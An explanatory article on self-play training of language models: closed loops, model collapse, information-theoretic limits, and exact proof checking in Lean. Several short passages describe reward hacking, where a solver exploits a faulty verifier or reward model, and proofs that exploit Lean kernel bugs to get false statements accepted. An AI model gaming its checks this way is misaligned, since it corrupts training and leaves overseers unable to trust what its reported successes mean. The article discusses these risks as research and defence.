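# Self-play on verbal premises: how far AI models can improve without empirical feedback

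## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Self-play means training an AI system on tasks or opponents that the system itself supplies. It became famous through programs that learned board games by playing against copies of themselves, and researchers now apply a version of it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The language model writes a problem, attempts it several times and gets a score for each attempt. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to write the questions, mark the answers or run an experiment.

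Self-improvement is attractive partly because expert annotation is expensive and hard to scale, as Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. They add that once a model is about as good as the people who mark its work, it may no longer learn much from their marks. A system that could improve by working over what it already has would avoid both problems. Whether and how far a system can do this may depend a good deal on what it is meant to get better at.

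Suppose the task is to prove a theorem from given axioms. Whether a proof is valid depends only on the axioms, the rules of inference and the steps, all of which are written down. A mathematician may spend ten years searching for the proof without needing to collect any new facts. Now suppose the task is to find out whether a new drug raises the survival rate of patients with a certain cancer. A system might have the drug's chemical structure, the textbook account of the tumour and the results for a dozen similar compounds. Even if all of that is true and the system reasons from it carefully, the drug could still fail, for example because the liver breaks it down faster than anyone expected. The usual way to find out is to give the drug to some patients and not to others, and count how many in each group are alive after five years.

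Verbal premises are the axioms, rules, recorded facts and other statements that a system already holds in text or formal notation. Empirical feedback is a signal that depends on how the physical world turns out, such as a measurement or the result of a trial. A system that works from verbal premises alone can compute for any length of time, and can store and reuse whatever it derives, but it receives no empirical feedback. In principle, this restriction doesn't seem to limit what the system can work out about the theorem. For the drug, it might be a severe limit, or a smaller one than most people would guess, since the premises can include a lot of evidence that nobody has yet put together. Many questions fall between these two. For example, whether a bridge will hold depends partly on calculation and partly on the actual properties of the steel.

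*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) defines the restricted setting precisely. A closed system, with no inputs or outputs, contains an agent that changes over time. An observer outside the system measures the agent's performance, but the agent never receives that measurement and must learn from a stand-in within the system, such as a reward function. Schaul names three conditions for improvement: the stand-in must stay aligned with what the observer cares about, the agent's experience must be broad enough, and there must be enough computing power. When the agent's own inputs and outputs are language, Schaul calls the process Socratic learning, after Socrates, who sought knowledge by questioning people rather than by making observations. An example would be a circle of philosophers deliberating undisturbed for millennia.

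Schaul's worked example is mathematical. The closed system contains a program that verifies proofs, a collection of theorems and conjectures, a reward of +1 for each newly verified proof, and an initially empty store of lemmas that the agent adds to as it works. The observer stops the system once it proves the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when Schaul wrote. Schaul concedes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty about feedback. It is much less obvious what a closed system could contain that would give a reward of +1 when a drug prolongs lives.

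### How a language model learns

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. Developers set the weights mainly by pretraining. They run an enormous amount of human-written text through the model, and at each position the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.69 when *p* is one half, about 0.11 when *p* is nine tenths, and zero when *p* is 1. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that publicly documented models that were recent at the time were trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens.

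To produce an answer, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, recomputes the probabilities, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draws are random, the same question can produce a different answer each time. To train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek sampled sixteen answers to each training question, each with room for tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

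Reinforcement learning uses that variety. Each answer gets a score, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. In DeepSeek's training on mathematics, an answer scored 1 if its final result matched a reference answer and 0 if it did not. A gold label is a reference answer known independently of the model being trained. A verifiable reward is a score that a computer can work out by comparing an answer with a gold label or by running a program.

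The raw score does not drive the update directly. What counts is the advantage, the amount by which an answer did better or worse than the other answers to the same question. For *n* sampled answers with rewards *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the advantage of answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose the question is to add up the squares of the odd numbers below 12. The right answer is 286 (1 + 9 + 25 + 49 + 81 + 121). The model samples four answers, which are 286, 165, 506 and 165. Both answers of 165 leave out the 121, and the answer of 506 includes the even squares as well. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in the correct answer, including the working, with a weight of 0.75, and lowers the probability of the tokens in each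 wrong answer with a weight of 0.25. The reward depends only on the final number, so working that reaches the right answer by luck is reinforced as much as sound working.

If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the model would not have changed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that a model unable to produce even one correct sample gets no reward signal to learn from.

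DeepSeek's formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues drop this division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Later methods have kept the subtraction of the group's mean more often than the division within each group. *C-GRPO* (November 2026) still subtracts the mean for each question but rescales across the whole batch.

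### The proposer, the solver and the verifier

In the example, somebody had to write the question and supply the answer, 286. That is easy for one sum but much harder for long tasks in a realistic software environment, and *Explorer-Zero* (2026) cites a case in which generating the data took five months of human effort. Self-play gives this work to the system and divides it into three roles. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) call them the proposer, which generates tasks, the solver, which attempts them, and the verifier, which provides the training signal. One model can fill all three roles under different prompts, or an ordinary program can do the verifying.

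Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a loop in which one model proposes and solves tasks while a Python interpreter (a program that runs code) does the checking. With some detail left out, the sum-of-squares example would go through the loop as follows. The model, prompted as proposer, is given a few tasks from earlier rounds and an instruction to write something different. It writes a short program that adds the squares of the odd numbers below some limit, and supplies 12 as the input. The interpreter runs the program, which returns 286, and this becomes the gold label without a person or the model having to work it out. If the program had crashed, the loop would have discarded the task.

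The same model, now prompted as solver, is given the program and the input 12 but not the output, and answers four times. The interpreter compares each answer with 286 and returns 1, 0, 0 and 0. The update then runs as before. The proposer also receives a reward, which depends on how often the solver succeeded and is zero if the solver always or never succeeded. The task goes into a memory of past tasks, and the next round begins with slightly different weights in both roles.

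A checker is a verifier that is an ordinary program with fixed rules, like the interpreter here. Where no checker exists, a language model can act as a judge by reading and grading the answers. A majority vote, which takes less computation, treats the most frequent sampled answer as correct. On the four samples above, it would reward 165. The choice of verifier therefore matters a great deal. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) explains that a solver can exploit a faulty verifier, which corrupts the solver's training and then any choice of new problems based on its performance.

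"Self-play" is a slightly loose name for this process. In *Position*, the slides for their paper, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out that the proposer and the solver are not in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They compare the process to a learner drawing up its own curriculum. The difference affects what to expect from the process, because a chess opponent exploits every weakness it finds, while a proposer has no incentive to do so unless someone builds one into its reward.

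### Four degrees of closure

Researchers use words like "self" and "zero" loosely. In their survey, Yang and colleagues count a loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuing human supervision, even if it uses teacher models and outside verifiers. In *Absolute Zero*, "zero data" means no human-written training tasks, but the loop still uses an interpreter. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sorts reward methods more strictly, by whether the reward comes from the model's own outputs and probabilities or from something outside it. For a question about empirical feedback, it helps to sort loops into four degrees by what can still enter them once training has begun.

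1. The model alone. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) the model gets a topic, such as algebra word problems, and then sets its own questions and answers them, with agreement among its answers as the reward where no outside check is available. *J-Zero* (2026) uses a judge in place of agreement and trains the judge along with the other roles.
2. The model with unlabelled questions. People supply the problems but not the solutions. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this with puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is which from what the inhabitants say. For comparison, some of its training rounds use the true solutions to mark the answers.
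3. The model with a checker. A fixed program, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker, returns a verdict on each answer. The loop in *Absolute Zero* is of this kind.
4. The model with access to measurements. Someone, or some machine, carries out an experiment that bears on the model's answer, and the result goes into the score. For the drug, that means data from patients.

Training is a closed loop if, after it starts, no outside information enters except the results of checks by a fixed program. A model can train in a closed loop alone, with a checker, or with a set of unlabelled questions that people fixed beforehand. The loop is not closed if the model has access to measurements.

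The literature often calls both checkers and measurements "external" or "grounded", which makes them easy to confuse. A Python interpreter is a checker, because its output follows from the program and the rules of Python, and a patient person could work it out on paper. Zhao and colleagues describe their interpreter as a real environment and liken its feedback to the way people learn by interacting with the world. He and colleagues list scientific simulators with compilers and proof assistants as outside sources of reward. A simulator can be very useful, but for this purpose it is also a checker, because it consists of equations and constants that people wrote down earlier. If a real molecule behaves differently from the simulated one, running the simulator more times will not reveal the difference.

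Checkers also differ in what they can prove. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with verifiers that can reliably reject a visibly failed answer but cannot certify a correct one. Tests can show that a program is wrong, for example, but a program that passes all the available tests may still fail in a case they leave out.

### The evidence already in the text

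Every language model in these loops begins with pretraining on human text, much of which reports what people have observed, whereas a game-playing program can start with only the rules of its game. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a model whose developers published the make-up of their data, describes a mix of about six trillion tokens, with 76.1% from web pages and 13.6% from some 84 million academic PDFs. The open collection that Langlais and colleagues assembled includes scientific papers, theses and clinical trials. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) describes two medical models, PMC-Llama and BioMistral, whose developers continued a general model's pretraining on biomedical abstracts and full papers.

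So a model that has never had access to a laboratory has still been influenced by a very large number of experiments. If asked the question about the drug, it might combine two published trials that nobody had thought to compare and answer correctly. It would be reasoning from verbal premises alone, but those premises came from research in hospitals. "Without empirical feedback" can therefore only mean that the model receives no new measurements after pretraining. Anything measured and written down before then may already have influenced it.

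Gold labels can also bring earlier empirical evidence into training. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning included 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and related subjects, nearly half of them in chemistry, and the correct answer to a chemistry question is often the result of a past experiment.

Pretraining data has a cutoff date. For Llama 3.3, one of the models in *Facts Fade Fast*, the cutoff is December 2023, so the data doesn't include trials that reported in 2024. It does include older findings that later trials overturned, sometimes in many more copies than the correction. A closed loop starts from this mixture. Liu, Qi and colleagues describe proposing, solving and verifying as different transformations of the same information in the pretrained weights, and only something outside the model can add to that information.

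## Where improvement can come from when nothing new is observed

A model that has never been given the results of a drug trial can't learn them from its own output. A closed loop that only reworks the information already in the model's weights can at best preserve it, and will probably lose some of it.

Information theory has a theorem along these lines, the data processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, written *I*(*X*; *Y*), which is the number of bits by which learning *Y* reduces one's uncertainty about *X*. Let *X* be whether a drug works, and suppose the odds are even beforehand, so that there is exactly one bit to learn. A trial that gets the right answer nine times out of ten supplies about 0.53 bits. If a newspaper then reports the opposite of the trial's result one time in ten, the newspaper is right 82% of the time and supplies about 0.32 bits. The theorem rules out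 a change in the other direction. When *Z* depends on *X* only by way of *D*,

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

and this holds however clever the processing is and however long it runs. A perfect newspaper could get the figure back to 0.53 but no higher.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to self-training. Let *X* now be whatever determines the right answers to a task, and let *Z*ₙ be the model after *n* rounds. The model generates some data, and the next model, *Z*ₙ₊₁, trains on them. If nothing else enters, then

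*I*(*X*; *Z*ₙ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₙ)

In practice each round will usually lose something, because the sample is finite and the training is imperfect. Li and colleagues saw this kind of loss in a judge they trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. The judge had to guess what standards a reply should meet and then decide whether the reply met them. Although the replies stayed the same and its criticisms looked reasonable at every step, the judge accepted fewer replies each time and ended up rejecting nearly all of them.

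The bound loosens if some outside signal *S* also shapes the training:

*I*(*X*; *Z*ₙ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₙ) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*ₙ)

The last term is the information *S* provides about *X* beyond what the model already contains. Li and colleagues count real environments, proof checkers and fixed grading rules as outside signals, as long as the signal doesn't drift with the model.

### Models that train on their own text

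In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested what happens with no outside signal. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the generation 9 model continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

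Shumailov and colleagues call this decline model collapse. Early on, a model loses the rare cases. Later, its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, the successor cannot learn that the disease exists, and neither can any later generation. They prove that even if every generation copies the frequencies in its sample exactly, the process must eventually produce a single item repeated forever.

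Researchers disagree about how much model collapse matters for real systems, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. They point out that in the Wikipedia experiment, the error on real text rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That is a collapse if any deterioration counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues think catastrophic collapse would require developers to delete all their real data, which developers don't do, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously.

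In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories, then trained each new generation of models using stories generated by the previous one. The error rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier data.

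Their analysis of a simple linear model shows why. If new data replace old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. If data accumulate, generation *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. More data alone isn't enough. If the data set grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output, generation *i* adds an amount proportional to 1/*i*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit. Accumulation worked less well for one type of image model, whose error still rose slowly and whose generated faces lost details such as glasses.

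*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that the harm from synthetic data generally persists when it is mixed with real data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This doesn't contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can be bounded and still be higher than it would have been with real data only. They ask whether the error keeps growing over the generations, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares the mixture with the same total amount of purely real data.

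A self-play loop differs from all of these experiments because it scores what the model writes before training on it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this kind of selection makes synthetic data usable at scale. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, in linear regression, filtering can improve the model in the short term, depending on the verifier's bias and selectivity, but in the long run the model converges to the knowledge built into the verifier. If the verifier is a judge that is wrong about how the liver breaks down drugs, the model will end up with the same error.

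In more recent theory, collapse happens only under some conditions. In Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), *Language Generation with Replay*, an opponent picks a secret language and shows a generator valid sentences from it, but may slip in sentences that the generator itself produced earlier, mistakes included. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is valid and new. Replay does no harm if some fixed number of examples would be enough whichever language the opponent picked. If the number needed depends on the language, a generator can handle some collections of languages only without replay. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (October 2026) likewise notes that replacing and accumulating data can have very different effects, and that even accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

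### Why computation can substitute for observation

The data processing inequality limits what a system could know about *X* given unlimited time to think. This makes it an odd tool for analysing checkers such as the Python interpreter. A reasoner with unlimited time who knew the rules of Python would get zero bits from running the interpreter, but a real model does get something from it, because it can't trace every program correctly on its own.

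*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is sceptical about self-improvement but accepts that more computation can improve a system's access to information it already holds, up to a limit set by its inputs. That limit may be low for the drug, but it is very high for mathematics, because the axioms and rules of inference already determine everything that can be proved from them.

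AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, is the best-known example of a system that improved towards such a ceiling. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore possible continuations, and the rules determine the exact result of every move it tries. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's choice and to predict the eventual winner, which makes the next search stronger.

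Everything AlphaZero learned about chess follows from the rules, which fit on a page. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory therefore implies AlphaZero learned almost nothing, even though it played better than any human and needed megabytes of weights to do so. They attribute this to the theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could derive perfect play from the rules without a neural network.

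Their alternative starts by asking for the shortest description of some data *X* that an observer with limited time can use. The description has two parts. One is a program *P* that assigns probabilities to possible data, and its length in bits is |*P*|. The other is whatever the program fails to predict, which costs log₂ 1/*P*(*X*) bits, the same penalty that a language model pays in pretraining apart from the units. Let *P*⋆ be the program that minimises the expected total,

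|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

among all programs that run within a time limit *t*. Then

*S*ₜ(*X*) = |*P*⋆|

is the epiplexity of the data, and

*H*ₜ(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*⋆(*X*)]

is their time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure the observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures how much still looks random.

A string like 01010101… has low time-bounded entropy and low epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it. Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Now suppose a good pseudorandom generator stretches a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is only 128 bits, since the seed determines the rest. But an observer who can't search through all the seeds in the time available can't tell the output from coin flips, so the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits. In this sense, a deterministic program has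 increased the information by a factor of several thousand. But none of it is worth learning, and the epiplexity stays close to zero.

To find out when computation produces structure as well as noise, Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata. A row of 64 cells starts with random values of 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates each cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The model is given the initial row and has to predict the row after 48 updates. Under rule 15, the pattern is simple and the model learned it almost immediately. Under rule 30, the model made no progress. Under rule 54, it improved slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The estimate is roughly the area between the training loss curve and its final level, so a long, substantial decline gives a high score. The three rules are about equally short and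 take about the same amount of computation to run.

### Problems that come with their answers

Multiplying 101 by 103 by hand takes a few seconds and gives 10,403. Recovering the two primes from 10,403 takes more work, since someone who tries dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each following prime will succeed only on the twenty-sixth attempt. Finzi and colleagues use primes and their product to illustrate how the order of data can matter. The primes and the product determine each other, so an observer with unlimited time learns the same from either. An observer with limited time can easily predict the product from the primes, but may find it practically impossible to predict the primes from the product. This difference in difficulty grows quickly as the primes get longer, and much encryption depends on it.

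A proposer can use this gap to make labelled problems. It picks two primes, multiplies them, and gives the solver only the product. It already has the answer, even if it could not have factored the product itself. Checking the solver's answer is also easy, because it only requires multiplying two numbers. The sum-of-squares task from the loop in *Absolute Zero* would also work in reverse. The solver would be given the program and the output 286, and asked for an input that produces it. The interpreter can check any reply, and would accept 13 as well as 12.

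Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one, which gives a closed loop something to learn but doesn't guarantee that the loop will learn it. If the task is to factor the product of two three-hundred-digit primes, the solver will fail every time and learn nothing, as with rule 30. Useful tasks are those where the solver sometimes succeeds and its successes have something in common. When the solver factors small numbers, the common element might be a quicker way to do trial division, which may not be much use for anything else.

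Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games presented in two ways, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity. Models trained on that order were later clearly better than the others at judging which side had the advantage in a position, but about equally good at chess puzzles. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has absorbed, whatever that structure is about, so a detailed simulation of a liver that works differently from any real liver could presumably also score well.

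### Spending computation once and reusing it

A training loop can improve a model through new data or through computation over old data. In a board game, there is hardly any difference. When AlphaZero, which is given the rules, plays out another line of Go, it reaches positions it has never seen, and the results are correct because the rules determine everything about the game. Its successor, MuZero, searches with a model of the game that it has learned, and that model might be missing a rule. Searching a faulty model for longer won't reveal the fault, but playing some games under the actual rules will. Most text from language models is about things that no set of written rules determines.

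A language model can think at length and then train on the conclusion. Suppose it needs 10,000 tokens of working to solve a certain kind of problem. If it trains to produce the same answer in 500 tokens, it has learned no new facts, but it can now use the other 9,500 to get further. In this process, called amortisation, the system does a computation once and reuses the result. AlphaZero does this by training its network to predict the results of its search. Many practical systems mix amortisation with new data. OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v3, for example, trained mostly on real recordings that the previous version had transcribed. It would be surprising if Whisper improved much by training on generated transcripts without real recordings.

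One sceptical prediction from 2023 was that such gains would keep running out after two or three rounds, as they had until then. A language model that trains on its own better answers must be able to tell which ones are better. Once all its answers are of that quality, it can no longer do so. AlphaZero doesn't run into this problem so soon, because its search keeps finding better moves than the network's first guess.

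A limited gain can still be large. A model might be able to make practice material for spotting mistakes by inventing plausible ones and inserting them into sound arguments. The model should have room to improve as long as it recognises good work more easily than it produces it. The size of that advantage differs a lot between tasks and has to be measured.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran one such loop, R-Zero, for 15 rounds, which is much longer than usual. R-Zero has a proposer and a solver and uses majority votes in place of gold labels. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion weights. Its accuracy on competition mathematics peaked at round 4, stayed roughly level, and then declined from round 9.

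They also tried to measure how much new material each round contained. After each round, they trained a small language model on the questions and answers produced, and checked how much worse it predicted the next round's text than the text it had trained on. By round 3 the difference had fallen to about zero, meaning the loop was producing text much like the previous round's, so the 2023 prediction was accurate to within a round or two for this loop. The usual warning signs, such as the variety of the output, gave no clear signal. However, R-Zero has no checker, and a loop with one doesn't depend on the model's own judgment of which answers are better.

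### What a closed system needs

Schaul's view of the long run is more optimistic than that prediction. Schaul argues that if the agent gets well-aligned feedback and sufficiently broad experience, only computing power and time limit its improvement. Schaul treats a shortage of computing power as temporary and concentrates on feedback and experience.

A closed system can't correct errors in its own feedback. Reinforcement learning can fix behaviour that scores badly, but if the score itself is slightly wrong, further training will make the agent better at exploiting the error. In 2024, Schaul judged that no existing way of training language models provided good enough feedback. Next-token prediction compares the model's output with real text, but users want more from a model than text prediction. Human ratings are much closer to what users want, but collecting them means the system is no longer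 closed. A reward model that imitates the ratings keeps the system closed, but the agent can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

Broad experience is a separate requirement. Even a reward function that ranked every pair of answers correctly would not help if the agent never tried the better one. The experiments on model collapse show that a system that generates its own data tends to produce less varied output over time.

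Schaul proposes meeting both conditions by having the agent play many language games. A language game here is a set of rules for an exchange between players, such as a debate or a negotiation, that gives each player a score at the end. Designing a reliable score for one narrow game is easier than designing one for good use of language in general. Some process still has to choose which games are worth playing, but it can do so afterwards, based on whether playing them helped. The agent therefore still seems to need feedback, but on whole games, and a rough judgement about those may be easier to get right than a precise one about every sentence.

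In the hypothetical system that proves the Riemann hypothesis, the proof checker provides the feedback, and most of the difficulty is in finding things to try. The agent breaks theorems into smaller statements and proves some of them. Over time it learns to write reusable lemmas and can prove a larger share of the theorem collection. Schaul gives no estimate of how long this would take.

### Pretraining without any data

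Language models start from human text, so it is hard to tell how much of what they gain from self-play they had already learned from that text. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by starting with two networks with random weights. One network, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal programming language that can in principle express any computation. When run, each program outputs a string of bytes, and the other network, the learner, trains to predict each byte from the ones before it.

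The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs, and the obvious choice fails. If it got rewards for strings that the learner finds hard to predict, it could simply output random bytes, which are as hard as possible and teach nothing. In the terms of Finzi and colleagues, it would be maximising time-bounded entropy when the aim is epiplexity. The reward that Cowsik and colleagues settled on is, in simplified form,

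*r* = |*g* · *d*|

Here *g* is the direction in which training on the new string would push the learner's weights, and *d* is how those weights have changed since the halfway point of training so far, with each weight scaled by the optimiser's current step size. Strings that the learner has already mastered barely push the weights, and noise pushes them in directions unrelated to earlier progress. A string scores well if the learner can still learn something from it that builds on what it learned before.

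By round 512 the generator had written programs for Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences, none of which appeared among 164 million randomly drawn programs. The learner also picked up some general skills. Given examples of a task it had never trained on, such as reversing a string or looking up an entry in a list of pairs, it reached almost 100% accuracy with no change to its weights. It needed about eight examples to work out how to add two numbers.

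The main test was whether the learner got better at predicting natural data, including web text, photographs, speech, melodies and DNA. It did, and the improvement followed a regular curve,

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

where *L* is the prediction loss, *C* is the amount of computation, and *E* is a floor that more computation can't get below. For web text, α was 0.123, which means that ten times as much computation removed about 25% of the loss above the floor. Published figures for models that train on real text correspond to reductions of about 10% to 20%.

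This doesn't mean that a model learns English faster from self-play than from text. The exponent describes how quickly the loss approaches the floor, and Cowsik and colleagues expect the floor to be higher for a learner trained without real data. With a million weights, the learner's loss on web text was 5.34 bits per byte. Guessing at random gives 8, training on random programs gave 7.75, and large models trained on a lot of English get below 1. Training on strings from randomly generated grammars, a simpler method, worked better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

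"Zero data" also needs a small qualification. No natural data went into the weight updates, but Cowsik and colleagues used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, and they picked the reward after trying several others at small scale. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, so we don't yet know whether the curve continues at larger sizes.

Cowsik and colleagues explain the transfer by dividing what a model learns from data into two kinds. Universal structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, appears in data from almost any source. Contingent information is specific to one world, like the fact that a certain string of letters is the name of a city. Computation can generate universal structure without limit, but they accept that it can't generate contingent information, which has to come from interacting with the world in question.

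Cowsik and colleagues also started ordinary training from a self-play learner. On sound recordings, it needed 320 million tokens to converge, compared with 496 million for a network that started from random weights. On photographs, it needed 421 million, compared with 588 million. These comparisons leave out the computation used for self-play, which the researchers treat as needed only once because the same learner can be reused. The difference in loss between the two starting points was much smaller by the end of training.

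## Programs that check answers exactly

The Python interpreter in *Absolute Zero* checks one case at a time. Running a program on the input 12 shows only what the program does with 12. A proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs in a formal language, can settle a claim about every number at once. Most recent AI theorem provers use a proof assistant called Lean.

### How Lean checks a proof

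Programming languages sort values into types, such as whole numbers and text. Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type too, and a proof of it as a value of that type, called a proof term. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example that takes two lines in Lean: if P and Q are both true, then so are Q and P.

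```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

The first line is the statement, where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". The second line is the proof. It is a function that takes a proof of P ∧ Q, which consists of a proof *hp* of P and a proof *hq* of Q, and returns those two proofs in the opposite order.

Lean's kernel accepts or rejects each proof as a whole. It works out the type of each piece of the proof term. Since *hq* proves Q and *hp* proves P, the returned pair proves Q ∧ P, which matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the second line had ended in ⟨hp, hq⟩, the kernel would have rejected it, because *hp* proves P where the statement requires a proof of Q.

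Proof terms for serious theorems are too long to write by hand, so people and AI systems usually write tactics, short commands that build the term automatically. A bug in a tactic can't make a false theorem pass, because the kernel still checks the finished term. Lean's reference manual describes the kernel as minimal and limited to checking proof terms. According to *What is the kernel?*, it is kept small and separate to make the whole system easier to trust.

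A user should also check which axioms a proof relies on. Lean has three standard ones. If a proof fills a gap with the placeholder "sorry", Lean lists an extra axiom.

### Why errors don't build up over rounds

Suppose a solver proves a hard theorem in one attempt out of a hundred, and a grader accepts every valid proof but also one invalid proof in ten. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts all 10 valid proofs and 99 of the 990 invalid ones, so about 91% of the proofs it accepts are wrong. Training on these proofs would teach the solver to make more of the mistakes that the grader misses, and the next round would probably be worse. If the solver had been right half the time, only about 9% of the accepted proofs would have been wrong. A grader with a modest error rate may therefore do well on easy problems and fail on hard ones, where the solver has the most to learn.

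An exact checker accepts only valid proofs, however rare they are. It also stays fixed while the model changes. Lean applies the same test to a proof in round 200 as to one in round 1, whereas the judge that Li and colleagues trained on its own verdicts became stricter every round.

Lean's kernel has had bugs. In July 2026 its developers fixed two that let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found one of them with help from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug didn't affect comparator, a tool that rechecks a proof where the code that came with it can't interfere.

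The other bug did affect comparator, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). It became known after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and it turned out to exploit the bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. The independent checker nanoda didn't have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

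A kernel bug is the one kind of error that could build up in a loop like this. If a solver happened to exploit one, it would earn the same reward as for a real proof, and training would make the exploit more common. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends checking unreviewed AI-generated proofs as carefully as deliberately deceptive ones. Running several independently written checkers makes an exploit much harder to find, though evidently not impossible.

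### Expert iteration

The simplest way to train on a checker's verdicts is expert iteration:

1. The model samples several proofs of each statement in a collection.
2. The checker tests every proof, and the loop discards those that fail.
3. The model trains on the proofs that passed, with the same next-token objective as in pretraining.
4. The new model tries the whole collection again.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt and makes eight attempts per round. It then has about an 8% chance of proving the theorem at least once in a round. If training on proofs of other theorems raises the success rate per attempt to 5%, the chance per round rises to 34%, and a success adds a new kind of proof to the training data. The update doesn't use failed attempts, whereas the method with advantages makes them less likely.

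*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) traces this line of work back to GPT-f, an OpenAI model for the formal language Metamath, and to a later system that brought expert iteration to Lean. Expert iteration improves a prover quickly at first, but then progress levels off. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, attribute this to a shortage of correct proofs, since the model almost never proves the statements that remain.

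### AlphaProof

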